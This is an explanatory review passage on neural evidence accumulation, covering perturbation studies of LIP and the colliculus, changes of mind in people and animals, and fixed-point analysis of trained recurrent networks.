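A choice bias also only weakly supports the claim that LIP accumulates evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the bias to the effect of making one target less likely to be correct or less valuable. The loss of sensitivity to the evidence was inconsistent across animals. Their experiments show that LIP contributes to these choices, but not that it sums the evidence.

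### Interfering with the end of a decision

In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Gabriel Stine and colleagues studied the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from LIP and helps trigger saccades. Averaged across trials, firing ramped up in both areas, but on single trials LIP activity resembled diffusion while the colliculus fired in bursts. The largest burst began about 150 milliseconds before the saccade. The researchers proposed that this burst occurs when the evidence accumulated in LIP reaches the bound.

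If so, silencing the part of the colliculus that represents one target should raise the bound for that target only. In a race between two accumulators, the higher bound should make choices of that target rarer and slower. It should also make the monkey more sensitive to motion, because its decisions would rest on more evidence. The last prediction is the most informative, because a simple difficulty in moving the eyes should not improve sensitivity to motion.

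All three changes occurred in both monkeys. In the fitted model, the bound for the affected target rose by 31.9% after muscimol and by 6.6% after a saline injection. Responses to that target slowed by 0.18 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for simple saccades. LIP activity also kept building for longer, reaching 26.4 spikes per second before the choice instead of 20.6. This suggests that the mechanism that stops the decision lies downstream of LIP.

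To explain the results, the model needed a constant push towards the other target as well as the raised bound. The researchers note that an earlier experiment on the colliculus had found a bias without signs of a higher bound, perhaps because those monkeys were not ending their decisions at a bound. The monkeys answered with their eyes, so the colliculus may not end decisions reported in other ways.

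### Is LIP a copy, a contributor or replaceable?

LIP might only receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Katz and colleagues suggested that its decision signals could come from feedback or emerge through long training. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* suggests that feedback may also explain correlations with choice in other areas. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* (2025) reports that the choice of saccade modulates how LIP neurons respond to motion, even in a task where neither direction of motion is tied to a particular saccade. However, if no downstream area used the copy, stimulating or silencing LIP should not affect choices unless it also disturbed other areas.

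Another possibility is that several areas contribute to the decision. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) silenced a frontal and a parietal area in rats, both of which have activity that tracks accumulating evidence. Silencing the frontal area substantially impaired decisions, while silencing the parietal area had little effect. In mice, *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that silencing different cortical areas disrupted the use of evidence over different timescales. These results suggest that areas with similar signals can contribute differently to decisions, although the areas' roles may differ between rodents and monkeys.

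The third explanation, compensation, would require other neurons that can take over, and brain imaging offers some support for it. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced LIP and monkeys still sometimes chose a target on the affected side. Several areas in both hemispheres were more active on those trials. Jeurissen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which monkeys compensated for suppressed MT activity within a single trial, so even very brief silencing might fail to reveal an area's contribution.

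Sharing can also explain why stimulating an area might affect decisions when silencing it doesn't. Suppose two areas hold identical totals, A₁ and A₂, and when cued, the monkey chooses by the sign of A₁ + A₂. Adding activity to the first area can change a close decision. Silencing it leaves A₂, which has the same sign as the sum, so every choice stays the same even if no other area compensates. If the monkey instead responded when the sum reached a fixed bound, silencing one area would slow its decisions. The effects Hanks and colleagues found and the lack of effect in Katz's main task could therefore both be correct.

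A neural signal can thus track accumulated evidence and predict the choice even though the animal can decide without it. Such a signal may still contribute to decisions under normal conditions. When silencing an area does impair decisions, the cause may be disruption of other areas that depend on it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes an attempt to separate causal from noncausal signals by measuring how well activity in MT and another visual area, V4, predicts choices before and after the researchers silence local neurons.

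### Doing the same to a hidden state

A researcher can make similar changes to the hidden state h of a recurrent network. If the decoder's weights are β, the equivalent of stimulation is

h′ = h + δβ / |β|²

where |β|² is the sum of the squared weights. This moves the decoded DV by exactly δ and leaves every part of the state at right angles to the coding direction unchanged. The equivalent of silencing is

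h′ = h − DV · β / |β|²

which sets the decoded DV to zero. The researcher then lets the network continue from h′ with its usual inputs. For comparison, they can run the identical trial without the change, which is impossible in a monkey.

If the coding direction holds a running total that the network uses, the effect of a single push along it should persist and shift the eventual choice. The effects of repeated pushes should add up, unlike those of the current in LIP. If the direction holds only a copy, the decoded DV will jump but the choice should stay the same. A push of equal size in a random direction helps check that the effect is specific to the coding direction. Large pushes can put the network into states it never normally enters, so a safer version of the test replaces the DV with its value at the same moment in another trial.

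Suppose one unit holds a clean copy of the total, but the output depends on another unit that adds fresh noise at each step. A decoder trained on activity from before the response will give most of its weight to the clean copy. Pushing activity along β would then barely affect the choice, even though the network accumulates evidence. Setting the DV to zero could also leave the choice unchanged if the network holds the same total along another direction. Jeurissen's monkeys may have relearned the task over hundreds of trials. A network with fixed connection weights can't do that, but a second copy of the total could still produce the right answer immediately.

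## Changes of mind in people and animals

A change of mind is a reversal of the provisional choice before the final report, and it can happen even without stimulation or silencing. An accumulator should produce occasional reversals, because noise can push its running total back across zero. Other mechanisms can produce reversals that look much the same.

### Four causes of a reversal

Sometimes the stimulus itself changes. If an experimenter switches the direction of the dots halfway through a trial, a person or animal still tracking the motion should change their decision too.

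The motion can also fluctuate by chance while its coherence stays constant, and a person or animal that is still undecided may follow a brief drift in the wrong direction.

When someone starts to move towards one option, they have not yet used the last few hundred milliseconds of the stimulus. The brain may still be processing that evidence, which may favour the other option.

Finally, noise in the neurons, a lapse of attention or second thoughts about two equally good options can shift internal activity without any new evidence.

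To separate these causes, experimenters need to know what was on the screen at each moment, when it disappeared and which option the decider favoured at the time. It also helps to know how many reversals an accumulator should produce by itself. For drift-diffusion at 0% coherence with no bound, the probability that the total has opposite signs at an earlier time s and a later time t is

P(opposite signs) = (1/π) arccos √(s/t)

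If an accumulator with no bound starts at zero and receives only noise, the probability that it favors opposite choices at 200 and 400 milliseconds is 25%, compared with 15% at 800 and 1,000 milliseconds. Reversals therefore become rarer over time even without a bound at which the decider commits to a choice, so a decline in their number is weak evidence for one.

### Changing course in the middle of a reach

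An eye movement is too quick to redirect, so Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) used arm movements in *Changes of mind in decision-making*. Three people watched moving dots and pushed a handle to a target 20 centimetres away, on the left or the right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting circle, so nobody could gather new evidence during the reach. Even then, the hand sometimes set off towards one target, turned and ended at the other.

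Resulaj and colleagues counted a change of mind when the hand's path enclosed more than 0.1 square centimetres on the wrong side of the midline. In a control with 100% coherence, they found only two changes in 400 trials, both obvious lapses, so reaches that are merely crooked rarely meet this criterion.

Most of the changes corrected errors, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the reach than at the start. The non-decision time, which was between 300 and 400 milliseconds, seems to explain why their initial choices were less accurate. Evidence from the last part of the stimulus arrived too late to affect the start of the reach but early enough to redirect it.

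Chance fluctuations in the dots' motion, which Resulaj and colleagues measured on every trial, support this explanation. Fluctuations in the first 150 milliseconds tended to favour the initial choice, while those in the final few hundred milliseconds were only weakly related to it. On trials with a change of mind, the late fluctuations tended to favour the new choice. This pattern is hard to explain if people were only reconsidering old evidence or correcting a slip of the hand. The explanation combines two of the causes, since the motion fluctuated by chance and the brain was still processing it when the hand moved.

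In their model, ordinary drift-diffusion determines the initial choice, but accumulation then continues from the bound that the total has reached, +B or −B. If the total moves back by a distance Δ before a deadline T, the person changes course. Otherwise the initial choice stands. The fitted Δ was between B and 2B for all three people, so the total had to change sign but did not have to reach the opposite initial bound. The probability of a reversal is

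P(reversal) = Φ((μT − Δ)/√T) + exp(2μΔ) Φ(−(μT + Δ)/√T)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The drift towards the other option, μ, is kC if the initial choice was wrong and −kC if it was right. C is the strength of the motion, regardless of its direction. The table uses illustrative values (B = 0.5, k = 15, Δ = 0.9 and T = 0.3 seconds) that were not fitted to a participant's data.

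| Coherence | Initial choice wrong | Corrective changes, share of all trials | Erroneous changes, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3.2% | 38% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 6.4% | 28% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| 12.8% | 13% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 25.6% | 2% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

In the model, corrective changes are most common at intermediate coherence, as they were in the experiment. They require an initial error, which is rare when the motion is strong, and then enough evidence to undo it, which is rare when the motion is weak. At 12.8% coherence, the model reverses 39% of incorrect initial choices but only 1.2% of correct ones. For the three participants, the fitted model explained 63–85% of the variation in corrective changes across coherences and 76–99% of the variation in erroneous ones.

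A simpler rule would be to use all the remaining evidence and choose by the sign of the final total. With the values above, that rule would reverse 18% of choices at 0% coherence, compared with 10% for the two-bound model. Resulaj and colleagues found that it predicted more changes of mind than they observed. It also predicted that every change would come at the end of the available evidence, but some hands changed direction earlier.

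In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) found that physical effort affects changes of mind. They suggested that people demand extra evidence before changing their minds because redirecting the arm takes energy, and takes more as the hand gets closer to the wrong target.

### Reversals that late evidence may not explain

Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, also used a motion task, but found that people could reverse their initial decision without receiving new evidence after it. Most reversals followed unusually slow initial responses. The two-bound model does not readily explain this, because at a given coherence the total always restarts from the same level, however long it took to get there. Slow responses are more common when the motion is weak, which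 could account for part of the pattern, but Atiya and colleagues propose a separate mechanism.

A push to the arm can also trigger a reversal. Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, had people reach for a wide target with a reward at each end. On a third of trials, a robotic frame pushed the arm sideways soon after the reach began. Four of the 16 people never changed sides. The other 12 changed most often when both ends offered the same reward, and seldom when changing would have lost them most of the reward. This effect of reward suggests that the reversals were not simple reflexes. But they also depended on the strength of the push and the arm's speed and position, so a curved path does not always mean that the evidence has shifted.

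Attractor networks can also reproduce reversals. In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012) recorded people's mouse movements as they judged which of two or four directions dots were moving in. An attractor model that kept processing evidence after the initial decision reproduced the changes of mind, but a simple race between accumulators did not. Reversals in a movement therefore don't show that a person or animal decides by drift-diffusion.

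### Finding reversals in neural activity

A hand path shows only the reversals that happen after movement begins. Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) looked for earlier ones in *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*. They recorded 100 to 250 units at a time, each a neuron or a small cluster of neurons, from the prearcuate gyrus, a region of prefrontal cortex. Two monkeys watched dots for 800 milliseconds, waited through a delay of unpredictable length and reported their choice with a saccade. A linear decoder turned the activity into a decision variable (DV), and a change in the DV's sign marked a possible change of mind.

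Such a sign change may be a mistake by the decoder. Just before the cue to respond, the decoder predicted the choice correctly on about 86% of trials. If it were that accurate at two separate moments, with independent errors, its two predictions would disagree on about 24% of trials even if the monkey never changed its mind.

Kiani and colleagues used the unpredictable delays to check how well the DV reflects the monkey's preference partway through a trial. Until the cue arrives, a trial with a short delay is identical to one with a long delay, so the choices on short trials show what the monkey would have chosen at that point in a longer trial. The decoder was right on 76% of the trials with the shortest delays and 87% of those with the longest. The early DV therefore contained information about the monkey's preference but was wrong on about a quarter of trials.

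As earlier studies of behaviour would predict, the reversals were rarer when the motion was strong, corrected errors more often than they introduced them, and became less frequent later in the delay. These patterns are weaker evidence than the short trials, because a decoder that becomes more accurate with time and with stronger motion could produce all three through its own errors. Kiani and colleagues acknowledged that counting every sign change would include some spurious reversals, and reported that their conclusions did not depend on this criterion.

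After accounting for coherence and delay, they found no difference in final accuracy between trials with and without a reversal. They inferred that reversals happened mainly on trials where the monkey's early preference was likely to be wrong, perhaps because its attention had lapsed. The main analysis covered a period after the dots had disappeared, but the monkey was still processing the last of the motion early in the delay. The recordings alone can't show whether a reversal came from that late evidence, a memory, a lapse or an internal shift.

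### Choices with no noisy evidence

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, used a task without noisy evidence. Two monkeys saw a maze with two targets and several barriers, waited for a cue and reached for one target. On some trials, a barrier blocked one of the targets. On others, the monkey could reach either target and earned the same reward for both. Kaufman and colleagues recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) and primary motor cortex, and trained a decoder only on trials with one available target.

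Under a strict criterion that required a large swing in the decoded choice, reversals occurred on 13% of free choices but only 2% of forced ones. The free choices came from trials on which no barrier moved, so neither a change in the stimulus nor random variation in it could explain the reversals. This is the clearest evidence in monkeys for a change of mind that begins internally.

The decoder was somewhat less accurate on free choices, which could inflate the difference. To check that the decoder could track real changes of mind, Kaufman and colleagues opened a blocked route during the delay on other trials. The decoder showed a large swing on 40% of trials in which the monkey then took the new route, compared with 5% of trials in which it kept to the old one. The analysis ended 200 milliseconds before the movement, so it probably missed some later swings.

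Slow responses did not reliably indicate wavering. Monkeys that kept to the old route sometimes hesitated before moving, but the decoded choice never switched on those trials. In one dataset, free choices with no delay were also slower than forced ones, and slow responses in that case were associated with an early decision variable that pointed to the other target.

When a monkey changed its mind, the decoded choice passed through zero, but neural activity did not pass back through its state before the maze appeared. A one-dimensional readout can therefore make a monkey look undecided again when its neurons are in quite a different state.

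### Stopping the stimulus at a chosen moment

Kiani and colleagues had to rely on delays that happened to end at useful times. In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) decoded the decision variable during the trial and used it to decide when to stop the dots.

In a study by Peixoto and colleagues, two monkeys, H and F, judged the direction of moving dots and reported it with a reach. Electrodes recorded spikes in the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) and primary motor cortex. A linear decoder, trained on earlier data, used the spike counts to update its estimate of the decision variable (DV) every 10 milliseconds. The decoder began to predict the monkey's choice better than chance about 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared in monkey H and 215 milliseconds in monkey F. Its accuracy reached 98–99% by the end of the longest stimuli.

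In their first experiment, the computer turned the dots off when the DV reached a preset size between 0.5 and 5, and the monkey had to answer at once. Because the DV is in log odds, it makes a precise prediction:

P(choice matches the sign of the DV) = 1 / (1 + exp(−|DV|))

At a decision variable (DV) of 1, the monkey should choose the predicted side 73% of the time, and at a DV of 3, 95% of the time. The observed frequencies differed from the predictions by an average of 1.7 percentage points in monkey H and 1.9 in monkey F. Activity from the last 100 milliseconds predicted the choice better than earlier activity did, as expected if the decision was still changing.

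The DV on a single trial also predicted the monkey's choice better than the average DV did. A model given only the motion on the screen predicted 74.5% of monkey H's choices and 71.5% of monkey F's. Adding the average DV for that coherence and time raised accuracy by 2–3 percentage points, and adding the DV from the trial itself raised it by more than 10. This is strong evidence that moment-to-moment fluctuations in the DV reflect the monkey's current preference. It doesn't show that the neurons sum evidence, and Peixoto and colleagues say that their DV includes every signal that predicts the choice.

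### Catching reversals as they happen

In the second experiment, the dots disappeared once the DV had held one sign, crossed zero and then held the other, reaching a minimum size on each side. The monkey then reported its choice. The system detected 985 of these reversals in monkey H and 1,727 in monkey F.

As in the prefrontal recordings, the reversals were rarer with strong motion and became less frequent as viewing continued, and corrective changes outnumbered erroneous ones by more than two to one in both monkeys. Peixoto and colleagues also found a new regularity, that the DV crossed zero earlier when the motion was stronger.

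The monkey could answer only once per trial, so stopping the dots tested only its preference after the reversal. The evidence for its earlier preference comes from the first experiment, which showed that a decision variable of that size usually predicts the choice.

The test worked better in monkey F than in monkey H. On reversal trials, predicted and observed choices differed by an average of 3.8 percentage points in monkey F and 9.3 in monkey H, which followed its new DV less often than expected. Peixoto and colleagues concluded that something about the DV's recent history also affected monkey H's choices. If the DV were the complete state of the decision, its history should not matter. Selection could also explain the gap, because a computer that waits for a sudden swing will sometimes pick a moment when noise has distorted the DV, even if the DV is accurate on average.

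The computer did not change the motion before these reversals, and at a given coherence, fluctuations in the dots did not explain how large the reversals were or which direction they took. Peixoto and colleagues therefore concluded that variation in the stimulus was not the main cause. In the human experiment, however, late fluctuations tended to favour the new choice. The two results may be compatible. Monkey H made 985 reversals, only about 90 for each of the 11 combinations of direction and coherence, and a test of that size would usually miss an influence that explained 2% of the variance. Averaging over many trials, as Resulaj and colleagues did, can reveal such a weak influence.

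### Does the decision become harder to move?

The third experiment used motion pulses to look for a bound. When the DV reached 1, 2, 3 or 4, the computer added 200 milliseconds of weak motion to the left or right and then turned off the dots. The pulses added only 2% coherence for monkey H and 4.5% for monkey F, to avoid changing the monkeys' strategy. Over about 39,500 trials, the pulses slightly biased both the DV and the choices.

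A pulse moved the decision variable (DV) less when the DV was already high. Because a high DV also tends to occur later in the trial, Peixoto and colleagues compared pulses at similar times and then pulses at similar DVs. Pulses had less effect at higher DVs and at later times. They concluded that the decision has an absorbing bound, a level at which the accumulated total stops responding to evidence, and that this bound falls with time or urgency grows.

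A pulse's effect on the decision variable (DV) is better evidence that the decider has stopped accumulating than its effect on choices. Suppose a pulse adds 0.2 to the log odds whatever the DV is when it arrives. It raises the probability of the favoured choice from 73.1% to 76.9% at a DV of 1, but only from 98.2% to 98.5% at a DV of 4. The effect on choices would therefore shrink even if the decider never stopped accumulating. The effect on the DV should not shrink in a perfect accumulator, although firing rates that level off near their maximum could also make it shrink.

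The case for a falling bound is weaker. Peixoto and colleagues argued that neither a fixed bound nor a standard attractor network can explain the effect of time, because in both models a pulse's effect depends only on the current state. But the decoded DV is a noisy estimate of that state. Among trials with the same decoded DV, the later ones may be closer to commitment in ways the decoder misses, which would make time seem to matter even if the bound were fixed.

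### Why an absorbing bound allows reversals

If the total can't leave the bound, every reversal has to happen before it gets there. Drift-diffusion leaves plenty of room for this. At 0% coherence, a total that has covered a fraction f of the distance from zero to a flat bound will return to zero before reaching the bound with probability

P(return to zero) = 1 − f

If the evidence favors neither side on average, a total halfway to the bound has a 50% probability of returning to zero before it reaches the bound, and a total 90% of the way there has a 10% probability. The total must cross zero for the preference to reverse, though a total that returns to zero doesn't always cross to the other side and stay there. A reversal in the decoded decision variable (DV) is therefore compatible with an absorbing bound if the monkey had a preference but had not yet committed to it.

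The reaching experiment is different because the total has already reached a bound when the hand starts to move. In that model, the first bound starts the movement but does not end deliberation. The subject commits only when the total reaches the second bound or time runs out.

Resulaj and colleagues also ran a version in which people had to start moving on the fourth of five evenly spaced beeps. In the model that best described the results, a choice was final if the total reached an absorbing bound before the person had to move. People who were still undecided at that point set off in the direction the total favoured, and only they could change course. The same action can therefore reflect a completed decision on some trials and a provisional one on others.

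### Rats that have to keep changing their minds

When the dots keep the same average direction throughout a trial, committing early usually does little harm, but it is a poor strategy if the correct answer can change. For *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) trained five rats on a clicks task in which the correct side could change during a trial. At any moment, one speaker played an average of 38 clicks per second and the other played 2. The speakers swapped roles at random, once per second on average. After 0.5 to 2 seconds, the rat had to choose the side with the higher average rate at that moment. About two-thirds of trials contained at least one swap.

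Old clicks are a poor guide in this task. With a swap rate of h per second, the probability that the busier side is the same as it was t seconds earlier is

P(same side) = ½ (1 + exp(−2ht))

If the environment switches between two states at random with a hazard rate of h = 1 per second, the probability that it is in the same state is 84% after 0.2 seconds but only 57% after one second. Older evidence should therefore count for less, and the rats did discount it. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues fitted the rats' choices with a leaky accumulator that had no absorbing bound, so new clicks could always change the outcome.

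They used this model to estimate when each rat's preference reversed. They also recorded from neurons in the frontal orienting fields (FOF), the frontal area that Erlich and colleagues had silenced in rats. Of 579 active neurons, 103 fired differently before left and right choices. These neurons switched to signalling the new preference within about 100 milliseconds of a predicted reversal. Their activity followed the model's reversals more closely than it followed the swaps between speakers, which is evidence that the neurons were not simply responding to the latest clicks.

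The neurons' tuning also stayed stable. A single curve per neuron relating firing rate to accumulated evidence, multiplied by a gain that changed with time, explained, on average, 85% of the variance in tuning around reversals. The neurons did not seem to switch codes when the preference changed.

This method can't confirm that the rat's preference reversed on a particular trial. The reversal times come from a model with one set of parameters per rat, but Boyd-Meredith and colleagues note that a rat's strategy may drift. Averaging over many predicted reversals shows that the neurons generally follow them, but this is weaker evidence than stopping the stimulus and having the animal report its choice.

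### Reversals in one brain area and not another

In the ordinary clicks task, where the same side stays busier throughout, different areas seem to reverse at different rates. DePasquale, Brody and Pillow (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, analysed 141 neurons from the FOF, the posterior parietal cortex and the anterior-dorsal striatum of 11 rats. They fitted an accumulator with an absorbing bound to each area, using the clicks, the spikes and the rats' choices together. Between clicks, and without noise, its total a follows

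da/dt = λa

The total leaks away if λ is negative and grows by itself if λ is positive.

The best fit for the FOF had a positive λ and a low bound, so its total tended to move quickly to one side and stay there. The striatum's accumulator was close to perfect, with a slight leak. Reversals were most common in the striatum and least common in the FOF. A reversal counted only if the estimated total spent at least 50 milliseconds on each side of the decision threshold and moved a minimum distance from it.

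Rats were correct more often on trials with a reversal (85% compared with 76% for the striatum, and 88% compared with 74% for the FOF). They also responded more slowly when reversals in the striatum or parietal cortex happened near the end of the clicks. These links suggest that at least some of the reversals were real. Most of the rats' reversals occurred late in the trial, whereas reversals in the monkey recordings became rarer with time. Nobody has established whether the difference comes from the species, the brain areas, the clicks or the method of detection.

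The comparison between areas is indirect because DePasquale and colleagues used recordings from different rats for each area, and many sessions had only one suitable neuron. In the striatum, a model with separate noise for each neuron fitted better than one with shared noise, so a reversal estimated from one or two cells may not occur across the whole area. The low bound in the FOF model also limits how many reversals the model can produce. The FOF neurons that tracked frequent reversals in the other task came from rats that had learned to expect the answer to change, so the two results need not conflict.

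Experimenters have to record two areas during the same decision to find out whether one can reverse while the other keeps its preference. Kaufman and colleagues recorded PMd and the primary motor cortex together. When they decoded the two areas separately, they often saw similar reversals in both, but on some trials the decoded targets differed. These mismatches were about as common as expected from decoding errors, so they are not good evidence that activity in the two areas favoured different targets.

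## Looking for an integrator inside a trained network

To tell whether a trained network adds up evidence, a researcher has to study the rule that updates its hidden state at each step, and especially what happens to that state when the evidence stops. Decoding a decision variable that ramps isn't enough, because it can ramp for many reasons. The researcher can also read every unit and connection weight in the network, which isn't possible in a monkey, but the weights alone don't explain how the network decides.

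*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced a method that researchers still widely use to look for integrators in trained networks. It starts from fixed points, which are states that the network's dynamics leave unchanged while the input is constant. Near a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost like a linear system, which is easy to understand.

### From slow states to eigenvalues

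Write one update of the network as h(t+1) = F(h(t), u). The researcher holds the input u constant, often at zero, and measures how far a single update would move the state:

q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) − h|²

At a fixed point, q is zero. At a slow point, q is small but not zero, and the state drifts so little that it may count as fixed for the length of a trial. To find these points, researchers run an optimisation algorithm that starts from a state the network visited during the task and adjusts that state, holding the weights constant, until q stops falling. Each run ends at one minimum, so they repeat the search from many starting states.

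The simpler method of letting the network run until it settles would find only the stable fixed points. It would miss saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along one or a few others. In Wong and Wang's decision model, the decision starts at a saddle, so this method would miss that point.

The next step is to linearise. The Jacobian J is a table whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in unit i at the next step for a tiny change in unit j now. A small displacement δ from the fixed point then follows

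δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

Some patterns of displacement, the eigenvectors of J, keep their shape under this rule and only grow or shrink. Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue λ, so after k steps it is λᵏ times its original size. If λ is between 0 and 1, the displacement halves every ln(0.5) / ln(λ) steps.

| Eigenvalue | Time to halve | Left after 100 steps |
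|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 90% |
| 1 | Never halves | 100% |
| 1.01 | Doubles in 70 steps | 270% |

Whether an eigenvalue of 0.99 is close enough to 1 depends on the task. If each step represents 10 milliseconds, half the evidence is lost after 0.69 seconds. That leak is serious in a two-second trial but minor in a 200-millisecond one. The time constant of 0.80 seconds that Stine and colleagues fitted to one of their human participants would correspond to an eigenvalue of 0.988.

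A line attractor is a row of fixed points, each with one eigenvalue close to 1 and the rest well below it. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue points along the row, so a displacement in that direction persists while displacements in other directions fade quickly. The position on the row can therefore serve as a running total.

Sussillo and Barak illustrate a different arrangement with a system of two variables:

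dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has fixed points at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Because time is continuous here, an eigenvalue is a rate of growth, and the value that preserves a displacement is 0 instead of 1. The eigenvalues at (0, 0) are 0.37 and −1.37, so this point is a saddle. Both eigenvalues are −1 at each of the other two points, so nearby states converge there. A state that starts near the saddle moves slowly at first, then ends at one of the two stable points. This is a small example of attractor competition, which a researcher can identify from the three fixed points and their six eigenvalues.

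### Which inputs the network keeps

An eigenvalue of 1 shows that the network can store something, but not what. Consider two units, a and b, that follow

a(t+1) = a(t) + 0.5 b(t)

b(t+1) = 0.5 b(t)

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. If an input adds 1 to b, then b fades over the next few steps while a rises to 1 and stays there, so the network stores the input in a different unit from the one that received it. If an input instead adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from b, the values are 0.5 and −0.5 at the next step, then 0.25 and −0.25, and both soon approach zero, even though the input changed a, the unit that stores inputs.

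The amount that the network keeps is a + b at the moment the input arrives. The weights (1, 1) in this sum form the left eigenvector, which determines how much of an input the network retains. The right eigenvector, here (1, 0), gives the direction in which the network stores it. In general, an input that displaces the state by d leaves this trace along the slowest direction after k steps:

λᵏ (ℓ · d) r

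where ℓ is the left eigenvector and r is the right one, scaled so that ℓ · r = 1. To identify an integrator, a researcher therefore has to check that λ is close to 1, that the evidence has a substantial component along ℓ, and that the network's output depends on movement along r.

### Checking the account by perturbation

So far, this describes the network only near a few special states, and the network might rarely go near them. Sussillo and Barak tested the description directly in a network of 1,000 units performing a memory task. The network received brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three input channels, and each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel, so the network needed eight distinct memories.

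Searches from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the saddles controlled the switch from one memory to another, Sussillo and Barak increased the size of one pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other side, which is much better evidence for the saddle's role than its position on a plot.

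This network can retain information after the input ends, but it doesn't accumulate evidence. A weak pulse moves the state part of the way to the saddle, and the state then slides back to where it was, so two weak pulses with a long gap between them leave no more trace than one. A researcher who tested only for retention could mistake the network for an integrator.

Another of their networks had to output the average of the last two pulses, whose sizes could take any value in a range. It needed to store two continuous quantities, and the search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near the balanced value. The network had only two true fixed points, and states on the sheet drifted visibly when left alone for 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial took about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the connection weights,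 the sheet got worse and the output drifted more, but the average squared error stayed below 0.01 in the example they studied. A trained network therefore doesn't need a perfect line or plane of fixed points to accumulate well enough for its task.

### A line attractor that depends on the input

In 2013, Mante and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a network that received two sensory signals, each positive or negative, and a context cue that indicated which one mattered. The network's output had to match the sign of the relevant signal, regardless of the other. They explained its behaviour with a line attractor made of slow points, with a stable fixed point for each choice. The evidence pushed the network's state off the line, and the direction of the push relative to the network's dynamics determined how far along the line the state ended up. Both signals could therefore enter the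 network at full strength while only one had a lasting effect.

The two-unit example shows two ways context could achieve this. It could change the recurrent dynamics, and therefore the left eigenvector, so that the network keeps a different part of the same input, or it could change the direction in which the input pushes the state. A researcher can calculate both in an artificial network. This is harder in brains, and *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports that its experimental data could not separate the two mechanisms.

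Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, revisited a 100-unit network that performs this task and came to a different account. They object that researchers choose the threshold for a "slow" point subjectively, and that a linear approximation can't describe a region with several separate fixed points. Their method instead starts at a true fixed point and follows the curved surface on which the slowest dynamics take place. In this network, the surface was a single curve, and a polynomial equation for the position η along the curve reproduced the decisions of all 100 units:

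dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

When the sensory input was off, the curve had a stable fixed point near where trials began, and states drifted slowly towards it. When the input was on, the curve had two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable fixed point between them. Changing the relevant input moved the unstable point along the curve, and the choice depended on which side of that point the state started.

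A simpler equation illustrates the idea: dη/dt = η − η³ + s, where s is a constant input. If s is 0.1, the unstable point lies at about −0.10, so a state that starts at 0 moves to the positive choice. If s is −0.1, the unstable point lies at about +0.10, and the same starting state moves to the negative choice. The input produces the right choice by moving the unstable point, so it doesn't have to be summed sample by sample.

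The same network could thus appear to have a line attractor if a researcher searches for slow points with the input off, and competing attractors if the input is left on. The analysis with the input on is more relevant to the decision, since the evidence is present while the network decides. However, Marraffa and colleagues mostly hold the input constant and treat noise as a small disturbance, so their analysis is better at explaining which choice the network reaches than how much weight each noisy sample receives. Measuring those weights would still require pulses at different times.

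### Adding up words

The clearest case of a line attractor in a trained network comes from classifying text rather than from a dots task. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, to read a review one word at a time and label it positive or negative. They used three collections of reviews.

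In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, a search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. The curve lined up with the weights the network uses to produce its answer. When the network started from a typical state and received no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. At points all along the curve, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two each had a time constant of around 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest mode would keep about 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two would each keep about 17%.

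They then calculated ℓ · d, the amount the network keeps, for individual words. Positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. This held at fixed points all along the curve, so "great" had roughly the same effect whether the review so far had been favourable or hostile. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve. Together, these results meet all the conditions for an integrator, because the network takes in the evidence, stores it with little loss and uses what it has stored to answer.

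The account is incomplete. The linear approximation misplaced the next state by only about 10%, but these errors built up over a review, and a network run entirely on the linear rules classified reviews much less accurately. A sum of words also can't distinguish "not bad" from "bad, not". On Yelp, the best network reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a classifier that ignores word order. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier was slightly better than all four networks, so a more elaborate mechanism had little to add.

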